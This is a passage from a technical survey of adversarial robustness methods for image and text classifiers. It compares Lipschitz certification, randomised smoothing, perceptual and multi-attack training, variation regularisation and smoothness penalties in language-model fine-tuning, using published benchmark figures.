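A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. If a two-class network's score f(x) meets this condition and the sign of the score determines the answer, the answer can't change within a radius of |f(x)|/K around x.

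For the logistic model with weights (3, 4), the logit's exact Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, 5. At the point (0, 1) the logit is 4, so the guaranteed radius is 4/5 = 0.8, exactly the distance to the boundary. Multiplying the weights by ten, which made VAT's penalty almost vanish, raises the logit to 40 and the constant to 50, so the radius is still 0.8.

A global Lipschitz bound also covers every pair of inputs, including test images, whereas VAT computes its penalty only near the training images.

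Finding a useful K is difficult. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in general. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper limit, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

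One solution is to design the network so that this waste doesn't arise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds its network mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The other operations never increase distances either, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But a certificate also needs a large margin between the top class and the others, and according to *LiST*, a rigid limit on the constant often prevents a network from producing one.

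### Current certified results

The table gives results for Lipschitz networks and for randomised smoothing. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. They also train the classifier on the cases where the denoiser's mistakes harm classification most.

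| Dataset | Method | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sun and colleagues, smoothing | 0.5 | 70.5% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
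| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Sun and colleagues, smoothing | 1.0 | 74.0% | 48.0% |

Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet at radius 1, but the comparison isn't exact. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their 64% could easily be off by nine points in either direction. Their guarantees also have a small chance of being wrong, unlike those of Hu and colleagues. Choosing the noise level for each picture doesn't always help. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an existing classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 52.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, compared with 48.0% for their method. At radius 2, their method reached 17.0% and the existing classifier 0%.

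Certified L2 radii are small. According to Cohen and colleagues, an L2 radius of 1 allows a change of 8 out of 255 in 1,000 pixels, while an ImageNet image has about 50,000 pixels. Covering the standard L-infinity ball on CIFAR-10 takes an L2 radius of about 1.74. At 1.75, the method of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% of images. The original TRADES model keeps 53% accuracy under AutoAttack in the L-infinity ball, though there is no proof that a better attack wouldn't lower that figure. L2 certificates cover L-infinity attacks poorly and give almost no protection against fog or rotation.

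### Perfectly smooth and wrong

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, consider a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Its VAT penalty and Lipschitz constant are both zero. Under randomised smoothing, the votes would be unanimous at every picture, and the certified radius would grow without limit as the number of samples increased. A smoothness score alone would rank this classifier above every useful one, even though it is wrong 90% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. The accuracy-plus-stability bound gives the right answer, 90% plus 0%, because it includes ordinary error.

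A useful classifier can have the same fault on a single picture. If a network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a dog picture as "cat", randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 guarantees the answer "cat" within a radius of 0.58. Certified accuracy counts this picture as a failure because the test set includes the correct label. Someone who uses the classifier on a new picture has no label, and learns only that small changes wouldn't alter the answer.

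### When the true class changes inside the ball

A classifier can be right on every test picture and still be too smooth. An invariance-based adversarial example is a changed input that people assign to a different class while the model keeps its original answer. Tramèr and colleagues require the change to stay within a fixed distance, because otherwise an attacker could replace the picture with any other that the model gets wrong.

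Smoothness can cause errors because pixel distance doesn't match differences in meaning. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that gives the same answer throughout a ball of that radius around the goldfinch image must also classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. Training with a smaller ball doesn't protect against all the harmless changes of size 19.

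Jacobsen and colleagues show how a single blind spot can cause both kinds of error. Their artificial inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the dimensions. It is nearly 100% accurate on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length in the ignored dimensions. For a typical point this takes a change of about 0.7, and the classifier still answers "inner". To cause the opposite error, the attacker shifts some of an outer point's length into the ignored dimensions. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the answer changes to "inner". Tests for unwanted changes of answer would find only the second kind of error.

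Tramèr and colleagues also automated the MNIST experiment described earlier. For each test digit, their program searches the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for rotations, shifts and other small adjustments. It then moves the original towards that digit as far as the limit allows. The program doesn't use the model under test. They made 100 examples for each type of attack and showed them to 40 people, mixed with unchanged digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

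People all gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unchanged digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two. The next table shows how often each model agreed with people on the digits whose label had changed. The last column is for a model by Schott and colleagues that rounds pixels to black or white.

| Attack | Digits with a new label | Ordinary network | Trained on L-infinity, 0.3 | Rounded pixels |
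|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| About 25 pixels, any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |

The models trained or designed for robustness did worse than the ordinary network on all three attacks. The rounded-pixel model had a reported robust accuracy of 60% for L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, but it disagreed with people on 92% of these digits. This happens because faint strokes just below half brightness become black after rounding, while a person still sees them as part of the digit. A 1 with enough faint strokes added looks like a 4 to a person but is identical to the original 1 after rounding.

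The first row is based on only 21 digits, so the ordinary network's 33% represents seven digits. That figure also depends on the choice of ordinary network. In the 2019 version of the study, by Jacobsen and colleagues, the ordinary network agreed with people on none of the digits altered by up to 0.3 and on 54% of those with a few changed pixels. The larger gap at 0.4 is better evidence that robust training did harm.

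The certified MNIST model mentioned earlier matched the original labels on 96% of the 100 automatically generated examples at a limit of 0.4, and matched people's labels on 63%. These examples include those that failed to change people's answers. People settled on a new label for 37 of the 100 digits, so the model agreed with them about as often as they kept the original label. Editing digits by hand changed people's labels 88% of the time at the same limit, much more often than the program did, which is why the model did so much worse on the hand-edited set.

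A model can be this insensitive and still get excellent test scores, as Tramèr and colleagues show with an artificial dataset. The true class is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is +1 or −1, has little to do with the class in the wider world but matches it about 95% of the time in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. A model that uses only the second feature scores about 95% and resists every L-infinity change of up to 0.99. An attacker can therefore change the true class by moving the first feature slightly more than 0.5, without changing the model's prediction. On MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature of this kind, because it helps to identify an 8 in that dataset but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

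### Smaller and better-shaped balls

If the limit is small enough that the ball around each picture contains no picture of another class, a model can be constant throughout the ball without making this kind of error. A limit of 0.4 is too large for that, but the usual limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is probably small enough for most pictures. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, reliably fooled people on that dataset.

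On ImageNet, smaller changes can alter what a picture shows. In one cited example, a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain print, and Kannan and colleagues used that same limit to test logit pairing. Pictures of small objects are especially vulnerable because an attacker can replace the object without changing many pixels. A single radius for a whole dataset has to be small enough for its most vulnerable pictures, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of classes were much easier to confuse than others.

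Shrinking the ball doesn't remove the side effects of training either. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models with L-infinity limits from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger limits agreed less with people on the altered digits. A model trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on digits altered by 0.3 or more, which lie outside its training ball. They report some harm even at limits below 0.1. Smoothness inside a small ball doesn't require this, since a model could be constant there and respond normally outside it. The networks seem to have learned to ignore some features more generally.

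A better-shaped set would include harmless changes, however large, and exclude those that change the class. Suppose someone had a measure of distance under which every picture was closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Given one labelled example per class, they could classify any new picture perfectly by finding the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification task. The proof concerns a perfect measure, so a set based on an imperfect one might still be considerably better than a norm ball.

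They tested a partial remedy by training MNIST models on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly and then altered within an L-infinity limit. People know these rotations and shifts are harmless, so including them gives the model some information about which changes it should ignore. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but with large L-infinity limits they still agreed less often than an ordinary network did. High robustness at large limits also became harder to achieve, as it should when the limit is wide enough to include digits of other classes.

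## Ways of extending robustness to attacks not used in training

Smoothness inside a norm ball does not cover most harmless changes to an input. Attempts to do better either enlarge the set of changes used in training or add a penalty meant to work beyond that set. Designers often test these methods against an attack that they left out of training but already planned to test. An attack invented afterwards, perhaps to break that particular method, is a harder test. Almost all the results below come from the easier kind of test.

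### Training on several norm balls at once

The most direct approach is to train on every kind of change the designer can think of. Tramèr and Boneh ran a separate PGD search for each kind and trained either on the most damaging result or on all of them. They also proved that this approach can involve a trade-off.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the separate searches for adversarial changes under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms into one. At each step, their search tries three moves, one suited to each norm, projects each result back into the ball for that norm, and continues from the one with the highest loss. A search that begins by changing a few pixels a lot can therefore switch to changing all of them a little. The final change always lies in one of the three balls, so the model never trains on blends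 that fall outside all three.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network resists every attack.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
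| Separate searches, most damaging result | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Separate searches, all results | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Merged search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The merged search did best overall, mainly because it lost so little L-infinity robustness. Its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower than with L-infinity training and 9.1 points lower than with L2 training. Each step needs only one gradient, as in ordinary PGD, but these runs used 50 steps per image, while most adversarial training uses about ten.

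On MNIST, the merged search also produced less gradient masking. Nearly all the networks tested kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, but many lost much of it to an attack that uses only the model's predictions. With that attack included, training on the most damaging of the separate results gave more than 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings tried, while the merged search gave more than 50% in about four-tenths. The best network scored 65.2% under attacks similar to those of Tramèr and Boneh, but 58.4% with more kinds of attack and ten restarts.

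This kind of training assumes that the designer can list attacks in advance, and the networks in the last three rows had trained on all three norms. In one small experiment on MNIST, Maini and colleagues left L2 out of training, and accuracy under L2 PGD was only two points lower than with L2 included. Robustness to L1 and L-infinity changes can imply some robustness to L2 changes, so L2 robustness is the easiest of the three to get without training on it. The test relied on PGD, which often misses L2 errors on MNIST. Maini and colleagues see "no principled reason" why a defence should work beyond the changes it covers.

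Training on more norms helped less against random noise, blur and compression than training on L2 alone. On CIFAR-10 pictures altered in these ways, the merged-search network scored 74.2%, the L2-only network 82.7%, and an ordinary network 66.0%.

### Measuring distance with a network's features

Instead of listing attacks, a designer can try to describe every change that people would not notice. Even an imperfect measure of similarity could improve on pixel distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, which compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes two pictures. If φ(x) is the list of the network's internal activations for picture x, suitably rescaled, the distance is

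$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training uses the most damaging picture it can find within a distance ε on this measure. The search is harder than in a norm ball, because there is no simple formula for moving a picture back into the allowed set. The group's strongest attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), lets the picture leave the set but charges for it:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(x')-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\epsilon\big)$$

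Here 𝓛 is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image inside the set. Training uses a faster, weaker version of the attack.

Perceptual adversarial training relies on future attacks being hard to see, so it doesn't cover a conspicuous sticker. For attacks that are hard to see, its distance measure, LPIPS, seems reasonable. When Laidlaw and colleagues asked people how noticeable seven types of attack were, LPIPS matched the answers well.

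They then tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. The perceptual model resisted all five on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. It had trained on none of the five, but its designers knew about all of them, and the perceptual set contained most of the changes these attacks can make. In their tests, LPA succeeded on essentially every picture where the L2 or warping attack succeeded, and on others. The result is therefore good evidence for training on a larger and better-shaped set, but weaker evidence that robustness extends beyond that set.

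The models were also fragile to attacks within the perceptual radius used in training. LPA, which comes from the same paper as the defence, cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% on the ImageNet subset. Dai and colleagues later trained a perceptual model on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.5, and its accuracy fell to 2.2% under LPA with the same radius. A model trained with a radius of 1 kept only 9.8% accuracy when the attack radius was 0.5. These models failed because the quick search used in training missed errors that a better search could find.

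The model with the larger radius also classified fewer clean pictures correctly, 71.6% against 86.6% for the model with the smaller radius. On MultiRobustBench, a perceptual model has an average score of 58.49, according to figures in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. The TRADES model trained on L2 changes and extra synthetic pictures scored 65.44. The perceptual model required nearly twelve times as much computation as manifold regularisation, which scored 58.74 with a smaller network.

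### Variation regularisation

In 2022, Dai and colleagues asked what a designer can do when the set of input changes used in training is fixed and the attacker's set is larger. They call the first set the source, S, and the second the target, T. They count an attack as unforeseen only if T contains all of S and more. Most tests of perceptual training don't meet this condition, because their source set was larger than the target set.

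Split the network into a feature extractor h and a final part g that turns features into an output. In symbols, the variation defined earlier is

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2\Big]$$

Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. The theorem limits the gap between them:

$$L_T-L_S\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The constant ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and σ limits how fast the output changes with the features. For each picture, the gap is at most the difference in loss between some point in T and some point in S. That difference is at most ρσ times the distance between the two points' features. Since S lies inside T, both points are in T, so this distance is at most the largest distance between the features of any two points in T.

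Training can't measure V(h,T), because the designer doesn't know T. The bound becomes useful only if low variation over S guarantees low variation over T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which is zero at zero, never decreases, and satisfies V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor the training method could choose. Then

$$L_T\ \le\ L_S+\rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

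and reducing variation over the source tightens the limit on the loss against the unknown attack.

This depends on whether s exists. If S contains only the clean picture, variation over S is always zero while variation over T can take any value, so no such function exists without further restrictions on the model. When S and T are norm balls, the proof described earlier gives such a function for linear features. For neural networks, the only evidence is that a straight line bounded the group's measurements.

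Those measurements allow a check. For an L-infinity source of 8/255 and a target of 16/255, the slope of the line works out at about 1.72. One CIFAR-10 network had a source loss of 0.93 and a source variation of 4.90. With ρ = √2, the limit on its target loss is

$$0.93+\sqrt2\times1.72\times4.90\approx12.85$$

The measured loss was 2.44. A network trained to have low variation had a source loss of 1.26 and a variation of 0.98, which gives a limit of 3.64. Its measured loss was 1.76. The second limit is much closer to the measured loss, but it is still too high to be a useful guarantee, because guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30.

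In another case, the prediction was too low. For an L2 target of radius 1, the predicted limit for one network was 1.16, but the measured loss was 1.51. A valid bound can't be exceeded, so the estimate of the variation or of the slope must have been too small. PGD is a plausible cause, since it finds a large distance between features but not necessarily the largest. The theorem is more useful as a reason to try the penalty than as a way to predict robustness.

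The penalty itself is the source variation, added to the loss of ordinary adversarial training:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$$

In the main experiments, h outputs the logits and g returns them unchanged. The second search starts from two random points in S and uses PGD to move both, increasing the distance between their logits.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for one type of network. Training used either L2 changes of up to 0.5 or L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. In the last four columns, a picture counts as correct only if the network also resists the training attack, and the final column adds recolouring.

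| Training | Clean | Training attack | L-infinity, 12/255 | L2, 1 | Warping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 6.44% | 34.72% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| L2, with penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 13.43% | 40.74% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| L-infinity | 82.83% | 47.47% | 28.09% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| L-infinity, with penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 33.69% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 82.67% | 49.15% | 31.00% | 28.04% | 5.32% | 3.64% |
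| TRADES, L-infinity, with penalty | 79.11% | 48.98% | 32.08% | 26.54% | 16.21% | 11.78% |

The penalty made the networks more robust to warping, even though they never trained on it. It barely changed accuracy under the training attack and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3 to 10 points, or 13 on a larger network. A designer who tested only against the training attack would therefore see the loss but no benefit. TRADES already has a penalty like VAT's, but it did hardly better against warping than plain adversarial training until the new penalty was added.

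For the norm-ball attacks, AutoAttack's output-only attack found no errors that the gradient attacks had missed. The warping and recolouring results are less reliable because they come only from gradient attacks.

Dai and colleagues knew all the target attacks, so they could train the same type of network on them directly. This gave 27.23% accuracy against all the attacks together, more than twice what the penalty achieved, with 77.81% clean accuracy. The penalty therefore only partly makes up for not knowing the attacks.

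The penalty can also help against attacks in the source set. A network trained on recolouring kept 86.62% accuracy under the ten-step attack used in training, but only 39.11% when the attack took 100 steps. With the penalty, accuracy under the longer attack was 72.92%. Adding the penalty to perceptual training at radius 0.5 raised accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% and reduced L-infinity and L2 robustness by about seven points each.

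The second search can triple the computation needed for training. With L2 changes, using a single step for both searches reached 10.09% against all attacks, close to the 11.77% reached with ten steps. With L-infinity changes, a single step did not work well, which the group attributed to the poor performance of one-step adversarial training.

### How the penalty differs from VAT's

VAT compares the original picture with one changed picture, while variation regularisation compares two changed pictures. If both methods measured distance between logits, the largest distances would differ by at most a factor of two. Let A be the largest distance between the original and any changed picture. The largest distance between two changed pictures is at least A, because the original is itself in the set of allowed pictures, and at most 2A, because each changed picture is at most A from the original.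 Comparing pairs penalises steady slopes more than bumps. If the logit rises by 1 on one side of the original and falls by 1 on the other, the largest distance between a pair is 2, but if it rises by 1 on both sides, that distance can be only 1.

The choice between logits and probabilities has larger effects. In the logistic model with weights (3, 4), a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the logit up or down by 0.5, so the largest distance between the logits of two perturbed versions of an input (the pair distance) is 1 everywhere. VAT's penalty, by contrast, was about 14 times smaller at the point (0, 1) than at the decision boundary. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the pair distance to 10 but almost eliminates VAT's penalty at (0, 1). As with logit pairing, a model can't reduce the pair-distance penalty by becoming more confident. The sign of the perturbation doesn't matter either,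 because the search uses perturbations in both directions.

Like logit pairing, the penalty also falls when the logits shrink. Dividing the weights by ten cuts the distance to 0.1 without moving the decision boundary. The adversarial loss, which uses the true label, counteracts this shrinking. Some probably still happened, because the low-variation network in the check above had a higher source loss than the ordinary one even though the penalty slightly raised accuracy under attack. Shrinking alone can't explain the gains against warping, since dividing all the logits by the same number never changes the network's answer.

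### Adding attacks as they appear

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, assume, more realistically, that a defender will keep learning about new attacks. The defender trains a model on known attacks, deploys it, and fine-tunes it when a new attack appears. The model has to offer some protection against the new attack before the update, recover quickly afterwards, and stay robust to old attacks.

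Its penalty has the same form as VAT's, except that it uses logits. For each picture, it is the largest distance between the logits of the original and those of any changed version. Write d₁(x) for this distance when the changes come from one attack's perturbation set, and d₂(x) when they come from another's. The supporting theorem compares the losses L₁ and L₂ under the two attacks:

$$L_1-L_2\ \le\ \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

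M limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of pictures n grows. Neither set has to contain the other, unlike in the 2022 theorem. But before an update, training can reduce only the term for the known attack. The theorem therefore better explains why the penalty should protect old robustness during fine-tuning than why an unseen attack should become less effective.

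In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network was first trained on L2 changes, then updated as warping, L-infinity changes and recolouring were introduced one at a time. Each update used one attack per batch, favouring attacks with a high recent loss. The table shows the network's accuracy at the start and after all three updates. The hours in the table are cumulative.

| Stage | Clean | L2 | Warping | L-infinity | Recolouring | All four | Hours |
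|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% | 8.7 |
| Start, with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% | 17.2 |
| After updates | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% | 15.7 |
| After updates, with penalty | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% | 26.9 |

With the penalty, the network resisted all four attacks on 31.27% of pictures before it had trained on three of those attacks. The updates for training on those three took almost ten more hours and added less than four percentage points. An unregularised network needed all three updates to reach a similar level.

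Updating the regularised network on warping raised its accuracy against warping from 48.23% to 65.14%, but its accuracy against L-infinity attacks fell from 34.00% to 15.36% until the next update restored it. Between the two updates, an attacker who already knew about L-infinity changes would have succeeded more often than before.

The penalty reduced forgetting most when each update used only the newest attack. The update on warping lowered accuracy against L2 attacks by 24 points without the penalty and by 8 with it. The next update, on L-infinity attacks, lowered accuracy against warping by 43 points without the penalty and by 14 with it. But even with the penalty, accuracy against all four attacks was only 19.2% after the last update, so some training on old attacks is still necessary.

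Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image gave 37.44% accuracy against all four and 84.3% clean accuracy, and took 61 hours. Continual training took less than half as long, but its accuracy against all four attacks was 2.5 points lower. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class ImageNet subset.

In these experiments, the penalty used a one-step search, while the adversarial loss used ten-step PGD. Accuracy under L2 AutoAttack did not collapse, which fits the earlier suggestion that a one-step smoothness penalty can work if the same model also trains on strong attacks. VAT has no loss term for training on such attacks.

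The 2025 paper also provides a partly independent retest of variation regularisation, as the two papers share authors. It trained networks on one attack and tested them on twelve, including the Gabor, snow, pixel, wood, glitch and kaleidoscope attacks from the expanded ImageNet-UA, which the 2022 paper had not used. Nobody designed these attacks to break variation regularisation. The new tests used a weaker penalty than most of the 2022 tests and computed it with a one-step search.

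| Training | Penalty | Clean | Average of 12 attacks | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | None | 91.08% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| L2 | Two changed pictures | 89.99% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| L2 | Original and changed picture | 89.57% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| L-infinity | None | 85.53% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| L-infinity | Two changed pictures | 82.58% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| L-infinity | Original and changed picture | 83.18% | 50.02% | 5.52% |

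The two forms of the penalty performed almost identically, as the factor-of-two argument suggests they might. Both raised average accuracy by a few points, but an attacker who can choose any of the twelve attacks still succeeds on at least about 94% of pictures. On the six attacks missing from the 2022 tests, variation regularisation raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points after L2 training and 0.4 after L-infinity training, where accuracy against glitch fell by 4.2 points. The 2022 gain against warping was therefore unusually large.

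Penalising the effect of random noise takes less computation than the adversarial version and, in this test, worked at least as well against the twelve attacks together, reaching 8.36% accuracy after L-infinity training. But the noise penalty cut clean accuracy to 78.04% and accuracy under the training attack from 50.98% to 40.59%. Dai and colleagues also found that random noise generally did harm during fine-tuning, while the adversarial version usually helped.

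### Choosing which attack to train on next

Training on every known attack at every step becomes impractical as the number of attacks grows. Calibrated adversarial sampling starts with a model that is already robust in one norm and fine-tunes it on one attack at a time. It treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options whose value can be learned only by trying them.

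Each attack v gets a reward R_v, which is high if its own loss has been falling quickly and if the losses for other attacks have fallen while it was in use. The method picks attacks with probability proportional to a score, times a weight for how important the attack is:

$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

N_v is the number of times the method has chosen attack v, and N is the total for all attacks. The second term is larger for attacks chosen less often, so the method keeps returning to them. After 210 choices, the term is about 1.03 for an attack chosen 10 times and 0.52 for one chosen 40 times.

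A 2025 workshop paper, *Generalizing Robustness from $\ell_p$ to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, presented the method as a way to cope with unforeseen attacks. The version for a November 2026 conference, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, dropped "unforeseen" from the title. The new title is more accurate because the fine-tuning in the main experiments includes all 21 test attacks, so they were unforeseen only for the original model.

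On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised average accuracy under attack from 33.51% to 51.79%, and clean accuracy from 82.90% to 85.26%. Picking attacks at random with fixed probabilities gave 51.41% under attack. The 0.38-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so nearly all the benefit came from training on the attacks rather than from how they were chosen. A method that computes all 21 attacks at every step reached 52.07% but took about 20 times as long. These figures are averages, so some attacks may still defeat the model completely.

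One experiment added the attacks to training in groups. Glitch, kaleidoscope and blur formed one group, and overlay and distortion attacks formed another. Accuracy against each of these groups improved clearly when it was added to training. Training on the other attacks had not provided that protection.

The 2026 paper also reports results on MultiRobustBench, which includes a kind of warping not among the 21 attacks. Calibrated sampling averaged 61.87 on one network, ahead of manifold regularisation at 58.74. On three other networks, it scored between 0.3 and 2.5 points below the methods it was compared with, two of which needed far more computation. The paper gives no worst-case scores, and every earlier model did badly on that measure.

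## Smoothing the internal representations of language models

Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts the way pixel values can. For example, no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". But language models first turn each word or piece of a word into a word vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Each layer then computes further lists of numbers, called activations. VAT and its relatives can perturb word vectors or activations, which an attacker who can only type text can't do directly.

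### The ball around a sentence

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, joined the word vectors of a text into one long list and ran VAT's usual search on it. An average film review from IMDB, a standard dataset, has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, so its list has about 61,000 numbers. A model could make any perturbation negligible by learning word vectors with very large values, so they rescaled the numbers to have a variance of one.

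The rescaling lets us estimate what the ball contains. A vector of 256 numbers with a variance of one has a length of about 16. In the ordinary model, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" (one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors) was 0.361, so the two words are about 16 × √(2 × 0.361), or 13.6, apart. A radius of 5 for the whole review worked very well on IMDB. Almost every point in a ball of that size matches no text, because the radius is too small to turn "good" into "bad" and probably too small to turn it into any other word.

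A larger ball would cause the same problem as the large L-infinity limits on MNIST. The nearest neighbours of "good" in the ordinary model were "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent", in that order. A ball wide enough to include "excellent" would probably include "bad" too, and a model smooth over it would confuse praise with criticism.

Rewordings are even harder for VAT to cover. Changing "the film was good" to "the new film was good" moves three words one place to the right, which changes the numbers at every position after the first. It also adds 256 numbers for the extra word. VAT's perturbation never changes the number of words, so no radius is large enough to include a longer or shorter version of the text.

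Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow pointed out that the perturbed vectors match no word and an attacker presumably can't reach them. They proposed the method only to improve accuracy, not as a defence. It cut the test error on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%, while random noise cut it to 6.78%. On Rotten Tomatoes, where the reviews are much shorter, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspect that the penalty on unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled sentences, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

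Training also changed the word vectors, and "bad" fell from third to 21st among the nearest neighbours of "good". A text classifier can rearrange its word vectors so that a small ball around each one better matches similarity in meaning, whereas an image classifier can't move a 3 away from a 5 in pixel space. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) builds VAT's perturbation from directions towards other words in the vocabulary. This makes the perturbation easier for people to interpret, but the perturbed vector still usually lies between words.

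### Smoothness penalties in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a particular task, often with few labelled examples. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a VAT-like penalty at this stage, using the KL divergence in both directions. It finds the change to the word vectors with one gradient step from a random start, and limits the change to each number in a vector to 0.00001. SMART also penalises large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next.

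The method improved the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, a small test, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2%, or to 70.8% without the smoothness penalty. On MNLI, a much larger one, it rose from 84.5% to 85.6%, or to 84.8% without the penalty. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the small gain on MNLI but very little of the large gain on RTE.

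To test robustness, Jiang and colleagues used ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. A larger model scored 57.1% with SMART and 53.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. But both versions had trained on other ANLI questions, and nobody searched for errors in the finished models. The result therefore shows that SMART improved accuracy on hard questions, but not that it made the model resistant to attack.

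### Replacing words with similar ones

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, did attack finished models. Their attacks use only the model's output scores and replace words with similar ones until the classifier's answer changes. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news story from the AG News dataset, or 10% in an IMDB review, and the new text had to stay close in meaning to the original according to an automatic measure. The table gives accuracies with and without TextFooler, one of their three attacks.

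| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
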